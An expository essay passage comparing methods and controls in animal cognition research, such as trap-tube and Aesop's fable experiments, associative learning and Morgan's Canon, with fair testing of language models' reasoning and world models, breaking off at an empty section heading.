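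Critics have objected that the causal and arbitrary versions of such tasks are never quite the same. For instance, apes could find food by the rattle of a shaken cup but not by a recording of the rattle, and Penn and Povinelli replied that the recording did not sound identical. Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, therefore built an apparatus that let them change only the order of events. The experimenter dropped a ball into an opaque forked tube, and a "ding" or a "clack" showed which of two cups it landed in. The same sounds came after the drop in the causal condition, as if the ball had made them, and before the drop in the arbitrary condition.

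Four-year-old children chose correctly 62% of the time in the causal condition and 50% in the arbitrary one. Eleven chimpanzees performed at chance in both. This comparison is fairer and removes the objection to the older controls, but the chimpanzees' failure does not show that they ignore causes. They may find it hard to learn from sounds, as Civelek and colleagues acknowledge.

The closest control for a language model is a counterfactual problem, which keeps the logic of a familiar problem but changes a fact or rule the model is used to. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time sums in unusual number systems. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where each column carries at nine, it is 100. The models did far worse in the unfamiliar systems, so they had relied partly on habits specific to base 10. Wu and colleagues also asked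 simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rules, since a model could fail just by misreading the instructions.

### Pulling, pushing and fingers

Removing a suspected obstacle can show whether an animal failed unfairly. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, suspected that apes do badly with the trap-tube because they have to push the food away from themselves. They gave ten apes a tube wide enough to rake the food towards them, and nine preferred raking. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee learned to avoid the trap, and they stopped avoiding it when the tube was turned upside down, which made the trap harmless.

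Mulcahy and Call then gave the apes the original task, and all three that had succeeded earlier failed it. Anyone who had seen only that result would have underestimated them. But the failure also counts against their having a general understanding of traps, since food falls into a hole whichever way it is moving. Mulcahy and Call conclude only that some apes "may have some causal knowledge" of the task.

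Girndt, Meier and Call, in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, gave chimpanzees a single tool to place themselves, whereas Povinelli's chimpanzees had chosen between two rakes already in position, one of them behind a trap. Chimpanzees tested with two rakes were at chance for the first ten trials. With the single tool, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial.

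The eight chimpanzees that had solved the trap problem with their fingers instead of a tool later got a new version that differed in size, shape, colour and material. They solved it quickly, while all but one of a group of inexperienced chimpanzees failed in 150 trials. So the experienced animals had learned something that did not depend on how the first version looked.

Völter and Call tested how using a tool interferes with apes' performance on trap problems. Apes moved food through a maze with traps, using either their fingers or a stick. Some could see which paths were blocked, while others had only coloured marks to guide them. The apes that used their fingers did better than those that used a stick, which did not learn to avoid the traps even when they could see the blocked paths. But apes that had already learned to avoid the traps had no trouble with the stick. Using the stick therefore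 seems to make it harder to learn about traps.

A change like this is a fair accommodation only if the animal still has to solve the problem. A chimpanzee using its fingers still has to avoid the trap. Covering the hole would also have got the chimpanzees more food, but it would not have tested their understanding.

### The upside-down tube

Experimenters have often turned the trap-tube upside down to check whether an animal understands the trap. Capuchins and chimpanzees that had solved the ordinary tube still avoided the hole when it was on top, so researchers concluded that the animals were following a rule about how the trap looked.

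Seed and colleagues reject this inference. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so even one that understands the trap has no reason to change its habit. They also think success on this test is weak evidence, because success means showing no preference for either end. An animal might stop avoiding the hole because it understands that food cannot fall upwards, or because the tube no longer looks like the one it learned about.

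*Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics* (Silva, Page and Silva, 2005) reports trap-tube tests on adult humans. People tended to insert the stick at the end farther from the food even when they didn't need to, the same preference the monkey Rb had. Völter and Call add that the adults also avoided harmless upside-down traps. If this behaviour showed that an animal lacked causal understanding, it would show that most adult humans lack it too.

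The human results show only that the upside-down tube is a bad test, not that apes understand as much as people do. Adults who avoid a harmless trap could presumably explain why it is harmless, and would stop avoiding it if doing so put them at a disadvantage. Rb kept following the distance rule after the hole had moved, even though the rule was now losing it food.

They also illustrate what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which is judging animals against an idealized picture of human performance. The apes that kept avoiding the trap failed by comparison with an ideal person who would notice at once that it no longer mattered. Testing real people on the same apparatus can show whether they notice this.

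Seed and Call gave children the trap box that chimpanzees had solved with their fingers, and all eight three-and-a-half-year-olds solved it. In another version, a cover hid the traps and stickers showed where they were. None of eight four-and-a-half-year-olds solved this version, and only half of the six-and-a-half-year-olds did. Two of the children who failed did worse than chance, because they almost always moved the reward towards the sticker that marked the trap. Someone who had seen only the version with stickers might have concluded that four-year-olds cannot learn to avoid a trap.

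In 2006 Seed and her co-workers used a better control than the upside-down tube on rooks, which belong to the crow family. The birds first learned to avoid a trap that was sealed at the bottom. The other side of the tube was always safe. It had either a disc that the food could slide across or an open hole that the food could fall through. The experimenters then put the disc and the open hole in one tube, in two versions:

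- Stoppers closed both ends, so the bird had to pull the food away from the disc and drop it through the open hole.
- The tube rested on a shelf, so food that fell through the hole was stuck, and the bird had to pull it across the disc.

A bird that always approached the disc, or always avoided it, would fail one of the two versions, and a bird lost the food whenever it made a mistake. Only one of seven rooks solved both versions. If all seven had been guessing, each with a 5% chance of passing each version, the chance that at least one would pass both is under 2%, so this rook's success was probably not just luck.

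### Unfair tests for language models

A language model can fail a task because of the input format, much as an animal can fail because a stick is awkward to handle. Voudouris and colleagues use the splitting of numbers into tokens as an example of under-attribution. A model that reads digits in groups of three from the left receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 999999 as 999 and 999. The last token covers one column in the first number and three in the second, so the columns are hard to line up. In *Tokenization Counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that models added large numbers much more accurately when the numbers had commas, as in 1,234,567 and 999,999, where the last groups cover the same three columns. Commas don't change the sum, so the errors made without them were partly due to the format.

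People also often get help that models do not. In one line of research, models seemed worse than people at choosing the right verb in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, pointed out that only the people had received instructions and practice. When he gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

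A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of failure. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave puzzles to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. For n discs, the shortest solution takes

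2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 15 discs need 32,767 moves. The models had to list them all, and beyond a certain number of discs they always failed. Alex Lawsen replied that listing so many moves could exceed the length of answer the models were allowed to give. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for failing to do something impossible. When he asked models for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, they wrote correct ones.

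This is a good objection to the results on the largest puzzles, but it does not explain why a model that could list dozens of Hanoi moves correctly failed at a river-crossing puzzle that took only 11. That failure looks more like the result of having seen many examples of Hanoi and few of river crossing.

In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two ways of being unfair to a model. One is to overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the format of the problem or a limit on the length of the answer. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently.

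The second mistake is to deny that a system has an ability because its method is not human. This is easy to confuse with the legitimate complaint that a method fails on new cases. The method Farrer's chimpanzees used to match symbols was flawed because it would have been useless with a new symbol, not because a person would have matched them differently. If a network added numbers by a method no human uses, and the method worked for all numbers, it would be unfair to say that the network could not add.

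### A language model takes an animal's test

*Position* recommends five principles from animal research:

1. Design control conditions as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
2. Vary the materials, so that success cannot depend on one set of words or pictures.
3. Study the kinds of mistakes, and not only how many there are.
4. Keep behaviour apart from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats, for example, give young pups injured prey to practise on. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults think about what the pups know.
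5. Adapt the test to the subject, and take account of its limitations.

The fifth principle is open to abuse. The paper suggests that testing language models on physical reasoning hides their other abilities, since they have no experience of the physical world. Leaving out such tests may be sensible for someone studying analogies or grammar, but it would not settle whether a model can learn how the physical world works from text, which is one of the questions in dispute.

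The paper applies the principles to transitive inference in OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In the first experiment, a prompt listed six comparisons that put seven items in order, and the model then had to compare every pair. The prompts used either the words "bigger than" or the sign ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random eight-character strings.

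The second experiment copied a standard animal task. The model saw two unrelated words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. The experimenters had put seven words in a hidden order, from A to G, and trained the model on the six neighbouring pairs, with ten trials for each. The earlier word was always correct, so A was correct over B, B over C, and so on. They then tested the model on pairs it had not seen, such as B and F. They left out pairs containing A or G because A had always been correct and G always wrong, so the model could have got those pairs right without knowing the order.

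| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short list, A against C or B against D | 100% |
| Animals in their true order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| New pairs after learning from feedback | 40% |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. Its errors in the first experiment did resemble those of animals in one way. In all six versions, GPT-4o did better at comparing items that were far apart in the order, as pigeons, monkeys and people do.

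The result from the second experiment is less clear than it looks. The model learned each of the six pairs within three to five trials, then did no better than chance on new ones. This is what Farrer's chimpanzees might have done, since a learner that memorises the answer to each pair has nothing to say about B and F. But passing would not have required reasoning either. Suppose a learner gives each word a single strength, V, and always chooses the stronger word. To get all six training pairs right, it needs

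V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(D) > V(E) > V(F) > V(G)

and then B automatically beats F. *Position* notes that some explanations of animals' success on this task are associative in this way. A pigeon could therefore pass where GPT-4o failed, without being any better at logic.

The description of the test also contains a contradiction. The paper reports results for new pairs two to six steps apart, but without the end words A and G, the farthest pair is B and F, which are only four steps apart. Either the distances are wrong or some test pairs included an end word.

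The same pattern of results has led to opposite conclusions about apes and language models. Apes found food more easily when the cue made causal sense than when it was arbitrary, and Hanus and Call took this as evidence of understanding. GPT-4o did better when the order of the animals made sense than when it was reversed, and *Position* took this as evidence that the model's reasoning was unreliable.

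The difference is partly justified. GPT-4o had learned in training that elephants are bigger than mice, so it could answer many questions about the true order while ignoring the prompt. The chimpanzees had not learned in advance which bottle held the juice, but they had spent their lives lifting full and empty things, and Povinelli would say that they too were relying on what they already knew. Prior knowledge doesn't help with the random strings, so they are a better test of reasoning, and GPT-4o still got 92% right on them.

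Unlike today's leading models, GPT-4o does not work through a problem step by step before answering, so these results provide little evidence about current systems. The second experiment would be easy to repeat with those systems, and the results would be more informative if people also took the test in the same format, with no hint that the words were in any order.

### Animal tests in a simulated world

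In the Animal-AI Testbed, an artificial agent sees a small arena from its own position. It can move and turn, and earns rewards by touching green or yellow balls, which stand in for food. The food is in plain sight in some tasks, but in others the agent has to go around a transparent barrier, remember food that has rolled behind a wall, or find its way after the lights go out.

The organisers of a 2019 competition let entrants train their agents in the arena however they liked, but kept the test tasks secret. This guarded against the kind of memorising that Farrer had found. Agents could still fail unfairly, because one that steers badly may never reach the food behind the wall, even if it remembers where the food is. Easier tasks that need the same movements help identify such agents, just as testing a monkey with a plain tube shows whether it can use a stick.

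*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) connected language models to the arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received pictures of what the agent could see and replied with typed commands to move or turn. They completed some of the tasks without any special training, but children did better. Those models are now well behind the best ones. The comparison was also not entirely fair, because to reach a ball, a model had to estimate an angle and a distance from a picture and type them as numbers, while the children only had to steer.

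## Is the explanation without a world model simpler?

When experiments can't distinguish between two explanations, researchers often choose the simpler one. If a crow could have solved a problem by association, or a network by heuristics, they see no need to credit it with a world model. This makes sense only if the explanation without a model is simpler and being simpler makes it more likely to be true. Neither is obvious, partly because people use both "associative" and "simple" in several senses.

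### Learning from errors

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes a definition by the psychologist Celia Heyes in which the links formed by associative learning may either excite or inhibit. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known rule for how such links change in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes in one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV adds up the strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore an error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome.

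Suppose λ is 1 for food and αβ is 0.5 for every cue. A rat sees a light before each feeding. The light's strength rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first trial, to 0.75 on the second, and to about 0.97 by the fifth. The experimenter then adds a tone, which plays with the light before the food. The rat already expects the food, so the error is only 0.03, and the tone and the light each gain half of that, about 0.016. The strengths now add up to 1 and learning stops.

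A second rat gets the light and the tone together from the start. Its first error is 1, so each cue gains 0.5. The tone predicted food equally well for both rats, but only the second learned much about it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. It looks like reasoning, since a person might also decide that the light already accounts for the food, but the rule produces it with a subtraction and a multiplication.

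A network with a single layer can learn in the same way. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, y = Σwᵢxᵢ. If the right answer is t and the loss is ½(t − y)², the quickest way to lower the loss is to change each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. Let xᵢ be 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent. This is then the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with w for V, t for λ, y for ΣV and η for αβ. Rescorla himself called the two rules "virtually identical", as Rothschild notes. Even the last layer of a large language model learns in much this way. The weights for each possible next token change in proportion to an error, which is 1 minus the model's probability for the token that came next, and 0 minus the probability for every other token.

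The experimenter decides what counts as a cue for the rat, whereas a network with many layers computes its own cues in the other layers. It learns to do this through backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error.

The matching tasks that monkeys solved show why this matters. Take two symbols, A and B, and suppose the animal should go left if the left option is the same as the sample. A learner with one layer gives a strength S to each symbol as the sample and a strength L to each symbol as the left option, and goes left if the sum is positive. It needs

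S(A) + L(A) > 0 and S(B) + L(B) > 0

S(A) + L(B) < 0 and S(B) + L(A) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, and a total cannot be both positive and negative, so no amount of training will help. Adding a layer solves the problem. One neuron can respond only when the sample and the left option are both A, another only when they are both B, and the network goes left if either responds.

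Those two neurons have only memorised two pairs. A larger network trained on many symbols might compute whether any two symbols are the same, and it could learn to do so by the same rule. A network can both have learned by association and have a world model, because the first claim is about how it changed and the second is about what it now contains. Rothschild agrees that what associationist training produces "is not itself associationist".

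The 1972 rule on its own is much more limited, and some results contradict it. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes backward blocking, in which rats get the light and tone together first and the light alone afterwards. In the example above, each cue would have a strength of 0.5 after the first stage. The light's strength would then rise towards 1, and the tone's would stay at 0.5 because the rule changes only the strengths of cues that are present. But the rats respond less to the tone after the second stage, as if they had reconsidered its earlier role.

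Psychologists have repaired the rule, for example by letting the strength of an expected but absent cue change in the opposite direction from that of a cue that is present. Torresan and Baltieri ask whether the repaired models still count as associative. If "associative" describes any process that learns from errors, it also describes deep networks, and calling an animal's learning associative no longer implies that the animal lacks a world model.

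### Ravens, apes and the game of Go

Some researchers use the success of AI to defend associative accounts of animals. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, finds it paradoxical that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while researchers who study animals dismiss it as too weak to explain ravens' behavior.

Lind simulated two experiments that seemed to show planning. In one, orangutans and bonobos chose a tool that they could use only after leaving the room and returning an hour or more later. In the other, ravens chose a stone that would work an apparatus, or a bottle cap that they could trade with a person for food, and had to wait between 15 minutes and 17 hours before using it. The simulated animals learned two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of an action in a given situation. The other, w, is the value of an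 object or situation itself. After each step,

Δv = 0.2 × (u + w′ − v)

Δw = 0.2 × (u + w′ − w)

where u is the inborn value of whatever comes next and w′ is its learned value.

Suppose an ape picks up a tool, reaches the apparatus, uses the tool and gets food worth 6. If every w starts at zero, the first success raises the value of the apparatus to 1.2. The next time, picking up the tool leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the tool's value rises to 0.24. Value keeps spreading backwards until the tool is worth almost as much as the food. The ape will then take the tool without imagining what it will do an hour later.

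Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment, with the same settings throughout. Like the real animals, they preferred the useful objects. The simulated ravens also chose a bottle cap over a small treat. They did better than the simulated apes, as the real ravens had, probably because the ravens got more training and had learned that the other objects were useless.

The model makes predictions precise enough to be shown wrong, which is an advantage over most explanations in this field. It overestimated how often two apes would bring back the tool when they got food just for bringing it, without having to use it. They brought it on 2 of 16 trials, although Lind doubts that this result means much.

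The simulations also count against the simplest kind of associative learning. When Lind removed w, which left a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule for actions, the simulated animals never learned to choose the tool, and the simulated ravens took the treat. So the associative account that works has a component that this simpler rule lacks. Lind concludes only that one "cannot rule out" associative learning as a complete explanation of the two studies.

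The simulation also starts with a handful of predefined items, such as "tube" and "distractor", and actions, such as "take tube". A real ape has to recognise the tube from any angle and tell it apart from everything else in the room. The explanation must also include the mechanism that does this, which may not be simple.

The comparison with Go is weaker than the simulations. Lind cites *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and tree search means trying out sequences of moves on an internal copy of the game before making one. The chess program did this too. Hamrick, in *Analogues of mental simulation in deep learning*, distinguishes model-free learning, which finds good actions without learning how the environment works, from model-based learning, which uses a model of the environment to plan. Lind's simulated ravens are model-free, and he says they cannot simulate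 different outcomes. The Go program therefore had the ability that the ravens were supposed to do without. An earlier network that learned video games, which Lind also cites, is a better example because it was model-free.

### Stones in water

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Experimenters have given birds a similar problem, with food floating out of reach in a tube of water. They let the birds choose between large and small stones, between sinking and floating objects, or between a tube of water and a tube of sand.

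Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reanalysed all the published experiments, which covered 23,928 choices by 36 birds. The original studies had often judged birds by their total score, which mixes what a bird preferred at the start with what it learned. Ghirlanda and Lind estimated the two separately and found clear learning in many tasks, but an initial preference for the right option in only a few. According to dvm360's *Aesop's Fable Experiments Shed Light on How Birds Learn* (2016), the group-level results of 11 of 33 experiments looked like causal understanding, but trial and error could explain those as well.

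Learning during the experiment cannot explain a correct preference on the first trial. New Caledonian crows preferred water to sand on the first trial in two of three experiments. Ghirlanda and Lind suggest that the birds generalised from earlier training with stones, or were born with a liking for certain objects. Both explanations are plausible, but they are additional assumptions that the experiments had not tested. Ghirlanda and Lind recommend checking beforehand which objects each bird likes to handle.

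Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, analyzed individual drops rather than whole trials. A trial could contain up to 17 drops, and after each one the bird could see whether the food had moved closer. The birds learned from drops that worked but not from drops that failed, and what they learned in one task didn't help them with the next.

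The lack of transfer is good evidence that the birds did not see the tasks as versions of one problem. Hennefield and colleagues think the other finding makes higher-order reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule very well either. Under that rule, dropping an object into sand without bringing food closer should weaken the bird's tendency to choose sand, unless the bird already expected nothing from it.

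Hennefield and colleagues, who include Povinelli, conclude that these experiments cannot distinguish trial and error from causal reasoning. They also object to contrasting "associative learning" with "complex cognition" without defining either. If they are right, the experiments do not support the claim that the animals understand causes, but they do not show that the animals lack this understanding.

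### What AI adds to the case for association

Rothschild argues more carefully, and mainly about people. He claims that supervised learning, in which a system compares its output with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the error, underlies most of modern AI. A language model's targets are the words that come next. An image generator learns to predict the noise its trainers added to a picture. A chess program often has no target except the final result, so it learns to predict the value of a position from its own later estimates, much as Lind's apes learned the value of a tool. Associationists had long hoped to explain many abilities by one gradual process of this kind, and Rothschild thinks AI has shown that this can be done.

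This removes an old objection. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such networks could not explain structured thought. We can no longer argue that an ability must be non-associative just because it is impressive.

Whether brains learn this way is a separate question. Rothschild accepts that networks need far more data than people, and that nobody knows how a brain could carry out the networks' learning algorithm. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, because squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that the next moment of experience can serve as the target for a prediction, and that dopamine signals in mammals track errors in predicted reward, much as a chess program's learning rule does.

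He also stresses that what a network learns always depends on its built-in design as well as on error correction. Vision networks treat every small patch of an image alike, and language models have a built-in mechanism that combines information from different tokens. He overlooks the transformer that came to represent gravitational force when he says that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations. But that example supports his broader point, because the transformer succeeded only once its trainers let it use just the last two positions of a planet, and the learning rule stayed the same.

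### Morgan's Canon

Researchers who prefer associative explanations of animal behavior usually rely on a rule that C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, put forward in the 1890s. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if they can fairly explain it by a lower one.

Morgan used his Canon against George Romanes, who believed that dogs have a general idea of "good for eating", separate from any particular food. Morgan replied that a dog only has to recognise this bone or that biscuit as good to eat. He could still credit dogs with minds under the Canon, since recognising something as food is also a mental ability. The disagreement resembles the modern one over whether a chimpanzee has a concept of weight or only knows which stones take effort to lift.

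In *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, Karin-D'Arcy (2005) says that the many people who take the Canon to mean that the simplest explanation is best confuse it with two other principles. Occam's razor warns against assuming more things than necessary, and William Hamilton's law of parsimony applies the same idea to the causes of natural events. Morgan's rule is narrower and concerns when to credit other animals with faculties known from humans. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, also regards the simplicity reading as a misrepresentation. Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the human-like explanation was often the simpler one, and warned against it for that reason.

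In 1903 Morgan also added the qualification that the Canon does not forbid using a higher faculty to explain a particular action if there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

Karin-D'Arcy, who worked in Povinelli's group, defends the Canon with the example of a driver who moves off at a green light. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine, or may simply have learned that waiting makes other drivers honk. The behaviour is the same in each case, so an observer needs further tests before choosing the richest explanation.

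Critics object that Morgan's Canon is biased. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, quotes Elliott Sober's worry that the Canon may cause us to miss real similarities between animals and us. Jerry Fodor asked why the rule should not favour the higher faculty instead. Mike Dacey doubts that the Canon helps even when someone has overestimated an animal, because telling researchers to avoid human-like explanations does not help them weigh the alternatives.

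Curry thinks these objections apply to the usual reading of the Canon but not to the original one. He compares the Canon to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers painted to look like a cannon, because it can't refute a hypothesis but makes people stop and think. Piping plovers, for example, flap as if they had a broken wing and lead predators away from the nest. This looks like deliberate deception, but Curry reports that the birds do it whenever a predator comes near, whether or not there are eggs or chicks to protect. He thinks the Canon requires researchers to look for such evidence, but doesn't require them to accept the lower explanation without it. He considers the extra caution fair because people readily see purposes, even in moving triangles.

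This reading is easier to defend, but it makes the Canon much less useful to a sceptic, because the Canon then tells researchers what to test but can't settle a question that tests have left open. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's good argument for his canon*, find a stronger argument in Morgan's assumptions. He assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, if a lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think the higher one evolved.

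Many philosophers would rather drop the rule, but Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* finds that it still strongly influences the field. The researchers who use the Canon may not understand it as philosophers do, though. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who did not seem to think that the Canon separates associative from cognitive explanations.

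### Three ways to be simple

An explanation can be simple because it involves few kinds of process, needs few assumptions for each result, or is short overall. These kinds of simplicity can conflict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the explanation requiring the fewest evolutionary changes may involve more cognitive processes.

Counting kinds of process always favours Povinelli's first-order account if, as he and Henley hold, higher-order representations require first-order ones. An ape with a concept of force would then have everything that an ape without one has, and something more.

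But the extra component may make many others unnecessary. An ape with a concept of force still has to perceive ropes and stones, but it doesn't need a separate rule for each thing one can do with them. Povinelli and Henley list several perceptible signs from which people build their concept of weight, including an object's size, the effort of lifting it, the dent it makes and the sound of a collision. Suppose an animal uses these four signs in five tasks, such as cracking nuts and tipping a balance. If it links each sign directly to each task, it needs 4 × 5 = 20 links. If it first works out a single quantity, "weight", and uses that in every task, it needs only 4 + 5 = 9. With m signs and n tasks, the comparison is between

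m × n and m + n

With two signs and two tasks, both come to four. The saving grows as the animal's life gets more varied.

Karin-D'Arcy discusses an argument of this type that Andrew Whiten made in 1996 about understanding other minds. She replies that abstraction also takes processing. To see that a woman is eating, an observer must first process details such as her rate of biting, the food left on her plate and whether she is still sitting at the table. Predicting that she will take another bite because she is eating therefore depends on processing such details, even though it seems easier than working out the prediction from them directly.

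This is true, but an animal with 20 direct links has to process the same details, so both explanations require that processing. A better objection is that the single quantity need not be a higher-order concept. It could be a running average of how heavy things look and feel, with no idea of a hidden cause common to stones and planets. The economy argument is evidence for something between perception and action, but not necessarily for the kind of concept that Povinelli says only humans have.

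The two designs would also lead to different behaviour. If an animal with direct links learned a new sign of weight in one task, it would have to learn it again in each of the other four. An animal that works out weight first could use the new sign in all five tasks immediately.

### "It only predicts the next token"

In the debate about AI, people often appeal to simplicity by saying that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this argument "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They complain that people who argue this way rarely say which ability the model is supposed to lack.

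The main reply is an analogy with evolution, which favours whatever leaves more descendants. One could equally say that people are "just next-child producers", but nobody concludes from this that people cannot think. A simple objective can produce a complicated system if complicated abilities help to achieve it.

They admit that the two cases differ. Our ancestors' surroundings were perhaps richer than a collection of texts, and they had to compete for resources. But these differences would have to be part of an argument that models lack some ability, and saying that models "just" predict text is not such an argument. The premise that models are trained only to predict text is also out of date for most chatbots. Their later training now includes tasks with checkable answers, though in early 2025 predicting text still took up most of the data and computing.

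Hussain and colleagues are right that the inference is invalid. They do not claim that the analogy shows language models have a world model, and it does not. Their positive evidence for one is thin. They cite research suggesting that networks develop intermediate goals of their own, and they argue that a model might predict text better by representing its writers' aims. It might, but the network trained on taxi journeys predicted turns almost perfectly without a consistent map, so good prediction does not always require a model of what produced the data.

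Some people accept that a machine could think but want very strong evidence before concluding that one does, because users have been seeing minds in chatbots since the 1960s. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also tend to regard their own thinking as special. Both biases are real, but neither is evidence about what a particular network contains.

### Tables, rules and exceptions

The length of an explanation is the one kind of simplicity that people can measure, at least roughly. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the explanation that gives the shortest complete description of the data:

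total length = length of the rule + length of its exceptions

If a trap-tube is divided into 60 positions, with the food in one and the hole in another, there are 60 × 59 = 3,540 possible arrangements. The correct answer for each is "left" or "right", which takes one bit to record (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). A table of all the answers therefore takes 3,540 bits.

Suppose a program for Rb's rule, "put the stick in at the end farther from the food", takes 80 bits, and a program for "push the food away from the hole" takes 100, because it also has to find the hole. Rb's rule gives the wrong answer in 870 of the 3,540 arrangements, and listing those arrangements takes about 2,850 bits. But if the hole always stays at position 30, there are only 59 arrangements, and Rb's rule gets them all right.

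| Description | Hole always in the middle | Hole anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 59 bits | 3,540 bits |
| Rb's rule with its exceptions | 80 bits | about 2,930 bits |
| "Push the food away from the hole" | 100 bits | 100 bits |

The table is the shortest description and the rule about the hole is the longest when the hole is in the middle. When the hole can be anywhere, the rule is about 30 times shorter than either alternative. Whether the rule is the simplest explanation therefore depends on how varied the problems are.

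A law of gravity would be longer still, and the tube alone would not justify it. Say that the law takes 500 bits, plus 40 for each kind of apparatus to describe how it applies, while a separate rule for each apparatus takes 100. The law gives the shorter description once

500 + 40n < 100n

which happens at the ninth apparatus. An animal that meets only a few such problems in its life would save nothing by having the law.

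The bit counts for the rules are invented, and they depend on the language the program is written in. If the language has a built-in instruction for finding holes, the rule about the hole gets shorter. Similarly, apes may have evolved a sensitivity to the effort of lifting, in which case a rule about effort would be shorter for them than a rule about painted patterns. No one knows how an ape's brain encodes rules well enough to do this calculation for a real animal.

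The method also penalises vagueness. "The chimpanzee used some first-order relation" is a very short explanation, but it doesn't predict which end the stick will go in, so every choice still has to be listed. Povinelli and Henley say their account would have fitted any result in the rope experiment. Such an account doesn't shorten the description of the results until someone specifies the relation. Likewise, "the network has a world model" and "the network uses heuristics" are uninformative until someone specifies the model or the heuristics.

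### Does training find the short description?

A short description of a task may not accurately describe how a system performs it. A program could store all 3,540 answers, even though that would be wasteful. An explanation's simplicity is therefore evidence of how a network works only if training tends to produce simple solutions.

Neural networks do favour simple functions to some extent. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of them with no pattern. Yet even before training, the networks' design favoured simple functions strongly enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones. Training on data with a pattern then usually led to a simple function that fitted the data.

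This inductive bias against tables does not always favour world models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to give the right answer. The networks used only the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the experimenters shuffled the digits, the networks' accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles still indicated the right answer. The result resembles blocking, because the easier cue left little error from which the network could learn the harder one. A preference for simplicity would likewise lead a network to Rb's rule if the hole never moved.

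Networks can also memorise data that no short rule describes. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could learn completely random labels for their training pictures.

Also, a procedure that is short to write down may not be simple for a network. "Try every route on the map and take the shortest" is a brief instruction, but carrying it out takes many steps, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to choose the next turn. This may be one reason the network trained on shortest routes did not learn a usable map of Manhattan, even though a map and a search procedure would describe its data very compactly.

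Neither hypothesis should be the default for every system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests applying Morgan's Canon case by case, by first ruling out explanations based on abilities that researchers already know the species has. Networks are known to memorise answers and pick up easy cues, so it makes sense to test for these before crediting a network with a world model. This is a reason to run those tests first, but it does not make the sceptical explanation more likely when nobody has run them.

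The training data is a better guide to which explanation is likely. If a network was trained only on tubes with the hole in the middle, it more likely uses a heuristic. If it was trained on tubes with the hole in every position and still does well on arrangements left out of training, it probably represents where the hole is. A lookup table would have no entry for those arrangements, and Rb's rule would get about a quarter of them wrong.

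## What does looking inside a network add?

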